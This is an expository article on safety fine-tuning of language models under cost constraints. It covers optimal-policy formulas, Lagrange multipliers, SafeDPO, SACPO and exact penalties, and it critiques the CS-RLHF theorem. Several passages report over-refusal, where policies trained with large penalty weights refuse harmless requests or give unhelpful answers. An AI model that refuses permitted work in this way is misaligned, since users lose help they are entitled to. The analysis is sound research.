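$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

$Z_\lambda(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

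$$r - \lambda c = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_\lambda$$

Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the only best policy. Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a tilt of the reference model toward responses with a high net reward.

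Because an exponential is positive for every finite number, the best policy at any finite weight can produce any response the reference model can. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so this includes every harmful response. A finite weight therefore can't enforce a per-response limit exactly, even with a perfect cost model and perfect training. It can still make harmful responses extremely rare, and the formula gives their probability.

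### Two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a harmful answer and a refusal, and the reference model gives each half of the time. The harmful answer has reward 2 and cost +2, the refusal has reward 0 and cost −2, and $\beta = 1$. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z_\lambda$:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(\text{harmful})}{\pi_\lambda(\text{refusal})} = e^{(2 - 0) - \lambda(2 - (-2))} = e^{\,2 - 4\lambda}$$

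| $\lambda$ | Score of harmful answer | Score of refusal | Harmful share | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% | +1.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% | −1.52 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.25% | −1.99 |
| 5 | −8 | 10 | about 1.5 in 100 million | −2.00 |

At $\lambda = 5$, a user would have to ask about 45 million times for an even chance of one harmful answer, which for most purposes is effectively never. But every 4 points of extra reward for the harmful answer cancel one unit of $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 5$ a reward of 22 would bring its share back to 88%.

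Training under an average-cost limit would not raise $\lambda$ to 5 either. If a share $p$ of responses is harmful, the mean cost is $4p - 2$. A limit of −1 therefore allows $p$ to be as high as 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, which corresponds to $\lambda = (2 + \ln 3)/4 \approx 0.77$. A higher weight would reduce reward to gain safety that the limit doesn't require, so the multiplier settles at 0.77 and a quarter of the responses remain harmful.

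The same weight applies to every prompt. Suppose the harmful answer to a second, much rarer prompt has a reward of 6, with everything else unchanged. At $\lambda = 0.77$, the best policy gives that answer 95% of the time.

If the cost model gives the harmful answer the same score as the refusal, −2, $\lambda$ drops out of the ratio. The odds of the harmful answer are then $e^2$, and its share is 88% at every weight.

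Training runs often use a $\beta$ much smaller than 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is ten times as large, so the policy switches abruptly from one response to the other near $\lambda = 0.5$, where their weighted scores are equal. The harmful share is 88% at $\lambda = 0.45$, 12% at 0.55 and about 2 in a billion at 1. An average-cost limit of −1 now selects $\lambda \approx 0.53$, but it still leaves 25% of responses harmful, because the limit alone determines that share. With a small $\beta$, a moderately large weight therefore nearly eliminates harmful responses, but a small error in a weight near 0.5 can greatly change their share.

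### How the limit selects a weight

With the best policy known for every $\lambda$, finding the right weight becomes a problem in one variable. Inserting $\pi_\lambda$ into the Lagrangian gives what optimization theorists call the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of $g$ is $\tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, the limit minus the best policy's mean cost. Its second derivative is the variance of that policy's costs, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. This can't be negative, so the mean cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The right weight minimizes $g$, and at that weight the mean cost equals $\tau$, unless the policy already meets the limit at $\lambda = 0$. Because the mean cost moves in only one direction, Chittepu and colleagues can find this weight by binary search.

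They also restrict the search to a bounded range, since the lowest point may not exist otherwise. In the two-response example, only a policy that always refuses can meet a limit of −2 on the mean cost, so this limit amounts to a limit on every response. The mean cost approaches −2 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the dual function keeps falling and no finite weight minimizes it.

### An infinite weight

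Letting $\lambda$ go to infinity with the plain cost removes harmful responses, but the exponential factor also favors safe responses with lower costs over other safe responses. In the limit, the policy gives only the response with the lowest cost, however unhelpful it is. In the earlier comparison between an emphatic refusal (reward 1, cost −6) and a careful, useful answer (reward 3, cost −1), the refusal is already about 3,000 times as likely as the answer at $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, if the reference model gives both equally often.

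The flat charge $C$ that Kim and colleagues put on every harmful response avoids this, because it treats all safe responses alike. They show that, as $C$ goes to infinity, the best policy approaches

$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ sums over the safe responses only. This is the reference model restricted to its safe responses and then reweighted by reward. One could produce the same distribution by training for helpfulness alone, sampling from the result and discarding harmful responses until a safe one appears.

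Removing harmful responses completely adds little KL penalty. If the reference model answers safely only 1% of the time, restricting it to those answers gives a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which is a penalty of 0.46 points at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty is infinite only if the reference model never gives a safe response. Kim and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability $\delta$ of a safe answer, which they consider a mild assumption because a refusal is always available.

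The optimum gives harmful responses a probability of exactly zero, which a standard language model can't represent. The model's last layer computes a number $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these numbers into probabilities, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If every $z_i$ is finite, every token has a positive probability. Every response does too, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can push a harmful response's probability toward zero by driving some of these numbers further apart, but after finitely many steps the probability is still positive.

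### Preference pairs in place of $Z$

The formula is no use for generating text directly, because $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over more responses than any computer could list. DPO, the method that SafeDPO builds on, avoids the sum. In the rearranged formula, $\beta \log Z_\lambda$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the weighted score of one response from that of another. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for pairs of responses:

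$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that a judge guided by $r - \lambda c$ preferred, and $y^-$ is the other one. With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, the policy that minimizes this loss is $\pi_\lambda$, so no reinforcement learning is necessary. But people label helpfulness and harm separately, so nobody has labels for $r - \lambda c$, and nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance. Several methods get around this.

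### Relabeling at each weight

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, generate the missing labels with a reward model and a cost model. They score the responses in an existing dataset with both models, draw new preferences according to $r - \lambda c$ for the current $\lambda$, and run DPO on them. They then measure the trained policy's mean cost and adjust $\lambda$ according to how far that cost is above or below the limit. Each new weight requires new labels and another training run.

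The limit applies to the average cost. The supporting proof covers the ideal case, in which the relabeled dataset is very large and the model fits it perfectly. It does not bound how far a policy trained on real data may exceed the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, using five responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails. The last column of the table is a rough calculation, assuming that the costs are normally distributed and that the reported spreads are standard deviations.

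| Policy | Mean reward | Mean cost and spread | Implied share with cost above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |

With a limit of zero, Liu and colleagues consider $\lambda = 0.4$ the best choice. The theory supports this, because it gives the higher reward of the two weights and its mean cost is just under the limit, where the optimum should be. But according to the cost model, about half of the responses at this weight are probably harmful. This estimate is crude, though for Beaver-v1 it is fairly close to the 9.4% that Peng and colleagues counted on other prompts. Beaver-v1 started from a different model, so the table doesn't show which training method is better.

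### Finding the weight before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, train the policy only once. The dual function depends on the reference model, the reward model and the cost model, which all exist before training starts. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model, Alpaca-7B, and scored them with the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They estimated $g(\lambda)$ from the scores, found the weight that minimizes it, and then ran DPO on preferences drawn from $r - \lambda c$ at that weight. They can reuse the same scores to find the weight for a different limit or a different $\beta$.

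One variant doesn't need separate reward and cost models. It first trains one policy with DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels. It then uses the rearranged formula to score responses with each policy. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's.

Huang and colleagues also limit the mean cost, but they require it to be at least $b$ points lower than the reference model's. Adding a constant to the costs of all responses to a prompt changes both averages equally, so this limit needs no zero point, and a cost model trained only on rankings is enough. As with RAD, though, improving on the reference model doesn't guarantee a low level of harm. The largest $b$ Huang and colleagues tested was 5.4. Peng and colleagues measured a mean cost of 6.24 for Alpaca-7B, so if the two papers used similar prompts,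 even the strictest limit allowed a mean cost above zero.

Their main result supports the formula. For eight values of $b$ between −1.4 and 5.4, they used the samples to predict how much each weight would lower the mean cost, then trained a policy at that weight. The measured improvements matched the predictions well and nearly satisfied the limits. Trained policies therefore behave much as $\pi_\lambda$ should, at least for averages and over this range. The predictions and measurements both relied on the same cost model, so their agreement is not evidence about actual harm.

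The estimate may also miss rare responses. Suppose a harmful response has a reference probability of 0.1% and a weighted score 1 point higher than every other response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor multiplies its probability relative to the others by 22,000, so the ideal policy would give it 96% of the time. But 88% of samples of 128 responses wouldn't contain it, and a weight calculated from those samples wouldn't account for it.

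Huang and colleagues also prove that when the cost model has errors, the trained policy exceeds the limit by at most a constant times the size of those errors. They assume that some policy exceeds the required improvement, and that the truly best policy also meets the limit when the imperfect cost model scores it. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that the second assumption is hard to verify. Huang and colleagues also measure the cost model's errors on the reference model's responses instead of the trained policy's, so the constant has to cover the difference. With a small $\beta$, the constant may be too large for the bound to be informative.

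### One goal at a time

Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the exponential factor splits into a part for reward and a part for cost:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{proportional to } \pi_0(y \mid x)} \; e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi_0$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone. In the two-response example, it gives the harmful answer with odds of $e^2$, and the cost factor multiplies those odds by $e^{-4\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.77$, the odds fall to 1 to 3, as before.

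Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) use this to train in two stages in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (SACPO). They first run DPO on the helpfulness labels. They then run DPO on the harmlessness labels, with the resulting policy as the new reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A larger $\lambda$ lets the second stage move further from the helpful policy. Each stage uses ordinary human labels, the two sets of labels don't have to cover the same prompts, and a developer can start from any public model already trained for helpfulness.

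The theory assumes the right $\lambda$ is known, so Wachi and colleagues try a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$. To avoid training a model for each value, they also propose training a single overcautious policy at a large weight $\bar\lambda$ and averaging its network parameters with those of the helpful policy, with a share $q$ for the cautious one. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling would give exactly the best policy for a weight of $q\bar\lambda$. Averaging their parameters takes much less computation at run time, and they report that it worked well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to have the same effect.

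SACPO limits the average cost. Its guarantee assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features, and that the trained policy meets the limit under the estimated safety scores. The bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit then grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated scores and in $\lambda$, divided by $\beta$. If safety scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ multiplies the bound by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by 22,000. The same sensitivity makes the harmful share jump near $\lambda = 0.5$ in the two-response example.

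In the experiments, GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-teaming prompts for safety. SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both when it used DPO for the safety stage. In later tests by Peng and colleagues, however, the two judges disagreed about which method made Alpaca-7B safer.

The order of the two stages shouldn't matter according to the formula. Wachi and colleagues found roughly comparable results in both orders, except for a clear gap when they trained for safety first and set $\beta/\lambda$ to 0.01. They suspect that the model can't represent the ideal policy or that DPO didn't find it. They also used a different $\beta$ for each order, which could explain part of the gap.

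Du and colleagues also replace the per-response limit with a limit on the average. Their method, primal-dual DPO, trains a helpful policy first, as SACPO does. They then use the formula to express the cost in terms of the two policies' probabilities and fit the new policy to the harmlessness labels. With $y_h$ for the more harmful response of a pair and $y_\ell$ for the less harmful one, their loss simplifies to

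$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left(\log \frac{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_h \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_0(y_\ell \mid x)}{\pi(y_\ell \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

This is the same loss as in SACPO's second stage, but Du and colleagues adjust the weight over several rounds and train the policy again in each. Their method needs two models, where Safe RLHF needs three, and it doesn't require knowing $\lambda$ in advance.

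They prove bounds on how much reward the policy loses and how far it exceeds the average-cost limit. The proofs assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that human labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The bounds also depend on how well the preference data cover the possible responses, but a version that collects new preferences during training removes this dependence. In their experiments, the method did better than SACPO and about as well as SACPO's parameter-averaging variant. The method uses the same loss as SACPO, so its improvement over SACPO most likely comes from a better weight.

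### An infinite weight in the labels

SafeDPO does not need to find $\lambda$. It swaps pairs where necessary so that the safe response is always preferred to the harmful one, which gives the same labels as an infinite penalty weight on harm. Kim and colleagues prove that the loss on the swapped data equals the loss that the infinite-weight policy minimizes. The result assumes the minimum probability $\delta$ for safe responses, correct safety labels, and training that reaches the optimum.

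On a pair with one safe and one harmful response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, but the pressure to widen it weakens. At $\beta = 0.1$, once the harmful response's odds relative to the safe one have fallen by a factor of $e^{50}$, the pressure from that pair is about 1% of its initial value. That is ample suppression for harmful responses in the dataset, but the policy's behavior on the many harmful responses outside it depends on how well the policy generalizes.

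To keep training widening the gap in such pairs, Kim and colleagues subtract a margin $\Delta$ from it. The optimum stays the same, because an infinite gap minus a finite margin is still infinite. In their tests, the safe rate was high without a margin and with margins up to 20, but a margin of 50 made the policy less helpful.

The swapped pairs matter more than the margin. When Kim and colleagues discarded every pair whose preferred response was harmful, the policy answered only 26.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts safely, compared with 100% for SafeDPO. Discarding a pair stops training from rewarding its harmful response but doesn't teach the policy to avoid such responses.

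The formula puts the harmful share of responses at zero, but the cost model still scores some of SafeDPO's responses as unsafe, even with larger models. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, it scored between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses as safe, and the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The other 2% to 5% reflect imperfect training, poor generalization or disagreement between the cost model and the safety labels.

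In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead interpret the margin as the finite penalty $C$ on harmful responses. This is correct with the original helpfulness labels. The loss is then lowest when the policy's preference for the safe response equals the difference in reward plus $C$. This is the best policy for that penalty, and it still produces a small share of harmful responses. But a very large $C$ makes training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs, and keep a moderate $C$ in the loss. After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair, so the ideal preference gap is infinite for any $C$, and $C$ works like Kim and colleagues' margin.

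In theory, a larger penalty $C$ never increases the share of harmful responses, but training can depart from the formula. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of $C$ from 5 to 50 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The best was 30, and from 40 upward the policy became less helpful without becoming safer.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Training can improve that ratio while lowering both probabilities, as long as the harmful response's probability falls by a larger factor. This couldn't happen if only two responses were possible, because making one less likely would make the other more likely, but a language model has many more. The lost probability goes to responses that appear in no pair and may have no safety label.

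In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) found that the probability of the preferred responses dropped markedly on Gemma-2 under both DPO and SafeDPO. They also found that $\beta$ doesn't control the result as the formula implies. On Llama-3.1, changing $\beta$ in DPO and SafeDPO had no predictable effect on how far the policy drifted from the reference model, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the quality of DPO's responses collapsed.

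Across eight model families, both methods made the policy very safe on red-teaming prompts, but also made it refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a competing method that pulls the probability of each response in a pair back toward its reference value, and they report similar safety with fewer refusals. They tuned their method's settings but ran the others with published defaults, which probably exaggerates its lead.

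## Fixed penalty weights and the claim of exactness

The methods above all have to find a weight that suits the limit, by adjusting it during training, calculating it beforehand or trying several values. A fixed penalty weight seems to avoid that work. According to the theory of exact penalties, if the penalty applies only to harm cost above the limit, any weight above a finite threshold gives the best policy that meets the limit.

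### Why a finite weight can be enough

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's mean reward minus its KL penalty, and $C(\pi)$ for its mean cost. The penalized problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(C(\pi) - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Unlike the Lagrangian, this gives a policy no credit for being safer than the limit requires. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the limit, and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier at which the ordinary Lagrangian settles. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), which deals with choosing among controllers, includes a short proof of the central fact. In the notation used here, it is

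$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \lambda^* \max\big(C(\pi) - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

So $\lambda^*$ is the most that a policy can gain per unit of excess cost. If the penalty weight is higher than $\lambda^*$, any policy that exceeds the limit loses more to the penalty than it gains from the excess, so the best penalized policy meets the limit.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove the general theorem in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. If the objective is concave, the constraint is convex and some point is strictly within the limit, then the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions for every $\lambda > \lambda^*$. Fine-tuning satisfies these conditions as long as the policy can be any probability distribution. Mean reward and mean cost are linear in the probabilities, and subtracting the KL penalty keeps the objective concave.

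*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an earlier version of the theorem that also allows $\lambda = \lambda^*$. Without a KL penalty, that condition is slightly too weak, because a policy that breaks the limit can tie with $\pi^*$ if its gain in reward equals the penalty for breaking the limit.

Exactness depends on the penalty's sharp corner at the limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, usually become exact only as the weight goes to infinity. Just above the limit, a squared penalty adds almost nothing per unit of excess, so a small breach always gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

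### How large the weight has to be

Nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance, but any policy that meets the limit with room to spare gives an upper bound on it. Call such a policy $\pi_s$ and its slack $\delta = \tau - C(\pi_s)$. At $\lambda^*$, the Lagrangian credits $\pi_s$ with $\lambda^*\delta$ for its extra safety, and $\pi^*$ still does at least as well. Therefore

$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_s)}{\delta}$$

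The bound equals the reward given up by switching to the safer policy, divided by the slack. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) states it for general reinforcement learning, and Wachi and colleagues have a similar result for language models with a KL penalty.

In the earlier two-response example (reward 2 and cost +2 for the harmful answer, 0 and −2 for the refusal), the optimum under a limit of −1 on the mean cost has $J = 0.37$ and $\lambda^* \approx 0.77$. A policy that always refuses has $J = -0.69$ and a slack of 1, which gives an upper bound of 1.06 on $\lambda^*$. One that answers harmfully 10% of the time gives a tighter bound of 0.90. A developer who doesn't know $J(\pi^*)$ can replace it with the highest $J$ possible without the cost limit, which is 1.43 here. The bound from the refusing policy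 then rises to 2.13, which is still usable.

For a real language model, the natural choice of $\pi_s$ is a policy that refuses when in doubt. Suppose rewards span 8 points and this policy's mean cost is 5 points below the limit. Apart from a small KL term, the bound is then $8/5 = 1.6$. If a stricter limit left a slack of only 0.1, the bound would be 80. When no policy has any slack, as with a limit that every response must meet, there is no bound.

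### Exactness in the two-response example

The following table compares three penalties in this example. The first penalizes plain cost, as Safe RLHF does at a given multiplier. The second penalizes the excess of the mean cost over −1. The third penalizes each response's own excess over −1, which is 3 for the harmful answer and 0 for the refusal. Each entry is the harmful share under the best policy.

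| Weight $\lambda$ | Plain cost | Excess of the mean | Excess of each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 25% | 1.8% |
| 5 | about 1.5 in 100 million | 25% | about 2 in a million |

In the third column, the harmful share stops falling at 25%. Any weight above 0.77, whether 1 or 5,000, gives the same policy. The penalty is exact because it reproduces the solution of the constrained problem, and that solution gives a harmful answer a quarter of the time. An exact penalty on the mean therefore enforces only the average-cost limit, and raising the weight further would not reduce the remaining harmful answers.

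Penalizing each response's excess harm reduces harm further as the weight increases, but with a KL penalty no finite weight brings it to zero. Without the KL penalty, a harmful answer would gain 2 points of reward and lose $3\lambda$, so any weight above 2/3 would eliminate harmful answers.

A squared penalty on the mean does slightly worse than the exact penalty. At a weight of 5, it leaves 26.9% of responses harmful, which slightly violates even the average-cost limit.

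The required weight also depends on the rewards. If the harmful answer's reward were 22 instead of 2, $\lambda^*$ would be 5.77, and a fixed weight of 5 would leave 88% of responses harmful. An adjustable multiplier would rise to 5.77 and bring the share back to 25%, but a multiplier capped at 5 would leave the same 88% harmful as the fixed weight.

The theorem doesn't hold exactly for trained networks, but fixed penalties have done reasonably well in simulated robotics. Milosevic and colleagues tested an exact-penalty method called C3PO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using a penalty weight of 30. It ended above the limit on two tasks, with mean costs of 38 and 53. PPO with an adjusted multiplier ended above the limit on four. C3PO also makes the policy approach the limit gradually, so the penalty may not be the only reason for its results.

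### The CS-RLHF theorem

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, fine-tunes language models with this penalty on the excess of the mean cost. In practice the objective also includes a KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out.

Let $R(\pi)$ be the mean reward, $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the penalized problem and $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the limit. The theorem assumes that no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. It has two parts: $\hat\pi$ has at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, and its mean cost exceeds $\tau$ by at most $\varepsilon$ if

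$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof of the first part is correct. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized score and $\pi^*$ pays no charge,

$$R(\hat\pi) - \lambda \max\big(C(\hat\pi) - \tau,\, 0\big) \;\ge\; R(\pi^*)$$

Dropping the penalty cannot lower the left-hand side, so $R(\hat\pi) \ge R(\pi^*)$. This holds at any weight, including zero, but it is a weak guarantee because $\hat\pi$ may get the additional reward by exceeding the limit.

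For the second part, Pandit and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Its penalty is then more than $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at least $R_{\max}$. Its reward is at most $R_{\max}$, so its score is negative. These steps are correct. Pandit and colleagues then claim that $\pi^*$ scores at least zero because it incurs no penalty, which would mean that $\hat\pi$ is not the best policy. But the lack of a penalty only makes the score of $\pi^*$ equal to its mean reward, $R(\pi^*)$, which can be negative under the theorem's assumption.

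A small example shows that the gap matters. A refusal has reward −10 and cost 0, a harmful answer has reward +10 and cost 0.9, and the limit is 0. With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the theorem requires a weight of 20. At that weight the harmful answer scores $10 - 18 = -8$ and the refusal scores −10, so the best policy always gives the harmful answer. It exceeds the limit by 0.9, although the theorem states that the excess is at most 0.5.

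The weight has to be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, because two policies' mean rewards can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$. Adding a constant to make all rewards positive doesn't avoid the factor of 2, because it doubles the largest reward.

With a KL penalty in the objective, the condition becomes

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{2R_{\max} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\varepsilon}$$

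The extra term is usually small. With a divergence of 4.6 and $\beta = 0.1$, it adds 0.46 to the numerator. The first part of the theorem changes more. It then applies to reward minus the KL penalty, so $\hat\pi$ can have lower reward than $\pi^*$.

The proof also needs $\hat\pi$ to be the global optimum. If training stops at a policy whose score is $\eta$ below the best one, the excess can grow by $\eta/\lambda$. The argument doesn't need concavity, though. It works for any set of policies, including the set a particular network can represent, as long as $\pi^*$ is the best policy in that set. The exactness theorem lacks this generality, but the CS-RLHF theorem allows some excess at every weight.

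Pandit and colleagues write that a Lagrangian approach can't give such a guarantee. For the safety part, this is mistaken. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes $R(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)$ at a fixed weight on the plain cost, then

$$\lambda\big(C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*)\big) \;\le\; R(\hat\pi) - R(\pi^*) \;\le\; 2R_{\max}$$

and because $C(\pi^*) \le \tau$, the excess is again at most $2R_{\max}/\lambda$. What a plain weight can't promise is the first part, because it may sacrifice reward for safety that the limit doesn't require. Rectifying the excess protects helpfulness, but it adds nothing to this bound on harm.

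### What a weight of 30 guarantees

CS-RLHF costs lie between 0 and 1, so the mean cost is roughly the share of harmful responses. This example uses $R_{\max} = 10$. At a weight of 30, the highest fixed weight that Pandit and colleagues tried, the published theorem allows the mean cost to exceed its limit by $10/30 = 0.33$, and the corrected theorem allows 0.67. If the limit were 5%, about 38% of responses could be harmful under the published theorem and 72% under the corrected one. Guaranteeing an excess of at most one percentage point would take a weight of 1,000 or 2,000, respectively.

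The main experiments used a weight of 20 and clipped scores at 50. If 50 is the only bound on the rewards, the published guarantee limits the excess cost to 2.5, and the corrected one limits it to 5. Since a cost can't be higher than 1, neither limit rules out any possible cost.

The exactness theorem can give the same weight of 20 good support when the limit on the mean cost is lax, but hardly any when it is strict. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and a refusing policy has a mean cost of 0.02 and scores 8 points below the optimum. The bound on $\lambda^*$ is then $8/0.48 \approx 17$, so a weight of 20 would enforce the limit exactly, at least for an ideal policy. With a limit of 0.05, the bound would be 267.

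### What the training code charges for

During training, CS-RLHF rectifies the average cost of each small batch. If the batch mean exceeds the limit, the program adds 20 times the cost update for every response in the batch. Otherwise it ignores cost and trains on reward alone. (As printed, the combined loss has the wrong sign on the cost part and would encourage harm. The trained policies became safer, so this is presumably only a misprint.)

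Suppose a batch has four responses and its mean cost is limited to 0.4. If one response is harmful with a cost of 1 and the other three cost 0, the mean is 0.25 and the harmful response incurs no penalty. If it is also the most helpful of the four, the update makes it more likely. With two harmful responses, the mean is 0.5 and the update acts to reduce cost in all four, including the safe ones. A penalty therefore applies only when the batch as a whole violates the limit, although Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness "non-negotiable" on the grounds that violations always incur a penalty.

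The batch mean is also noisy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that a penalty on an estimated average needs one estimate for the average and another for its gradient, and that this biases the update unless the algorithm takes extra samples or otherwise corrects for it. Noise can also make a fixed weight behave partly like an adjustable one. A fixed weight of 20 that applies in one batch out of ten works roughly like a constant weight of 2. If 2 is the weight needed to meet the limit, the policy should settle where about a tenth of the batches exceed the limit and its true mean cost is somewhat below the limit.

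The limits listed among the training settings, −0.4 and −0.5, are puzzling for costs that can't be negative. If they are meant literally, no policy can meet them, so the penalty applies to every batch. The constant then drops out, and CS-RLHF trains on $r - 20c$, a fixed weight on the plain cost like those that Dai and colleagues tested. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because $\pi^*$ doesn't exist. Alternatively, the minus sign may follow Dai and colleagues, whose constant $d$ is $-\tau$. The limits would then be 0.4 and 0.5, and a policy could meet them with 40% or 50% of its responses harmful. Or training may have used the classifier's raw output, before its conversion to the 0-to-1 scale. The limits would then make sense, but costs would not be capped at 1.

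### Policy results

Pandit and colleagues compared a penalty weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. With the lower weights, nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts had harm costs below 0.5, a modest improvement on Safe RLHF. With the weight of 30, all responses to ordinary and jailbreak prompts fell below 0.5, but many had low rewards because the policy avoided answers that were safe and useful.

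That loss of helpfulness is hard to reconcile with an exact penalty. Above $\lambda^*$, a higher weight should leave the policy unchanged, and a limit on the mean should leave some harmful responses in place. Instead, safety rose and helpfulness fell, as one would expect if the weight always applied to the plain cost. An unattainable limit would also produce this pattern, and training that stops far from the optimum could too. The comparison also changes both the size of the weight and whether it varies.

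In the main test of 120 jailbreak prompts, the CS-RLHF policy answered 106 safely and the Safe RLHF policy answered 22 safely. These counts come from the CS-RLHF cost model, which was also used to train the CS-RLHF policy, so they probably overstate that policy's safety. Human evaluators confirmed a large difference on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts in ten categories, where they found 17 unsafe responses from CS-RLHF and 86 from Safe RLHF. JailbreakBench is not entirely independent either, because the cost model's data included 200 prompts written along similar lines.

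These results also reflect the new cost model. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Pandit and colleagues separate the cost model's effect from the fixed weight's by training a policy for each combination. The table gives the results on JailbreakBench. WildGuard is a safety classifier from another research group.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (humans) | Safe and helpful (humans) | Safe (WildGuard) |
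|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed weight | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Compared with the multiplier, the fixed weight raised the safe rate by 10.5 points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. Switching to the new cost model raised it somewhat more, by 14 points with the multiplier and 24 with the fixed weight. The pattern was the same on prompts from the team's own collection, where the fixed weight gave gains of 6 and 18 points. So the objective seems to matter, and the better safety didn't come from refusing everything.

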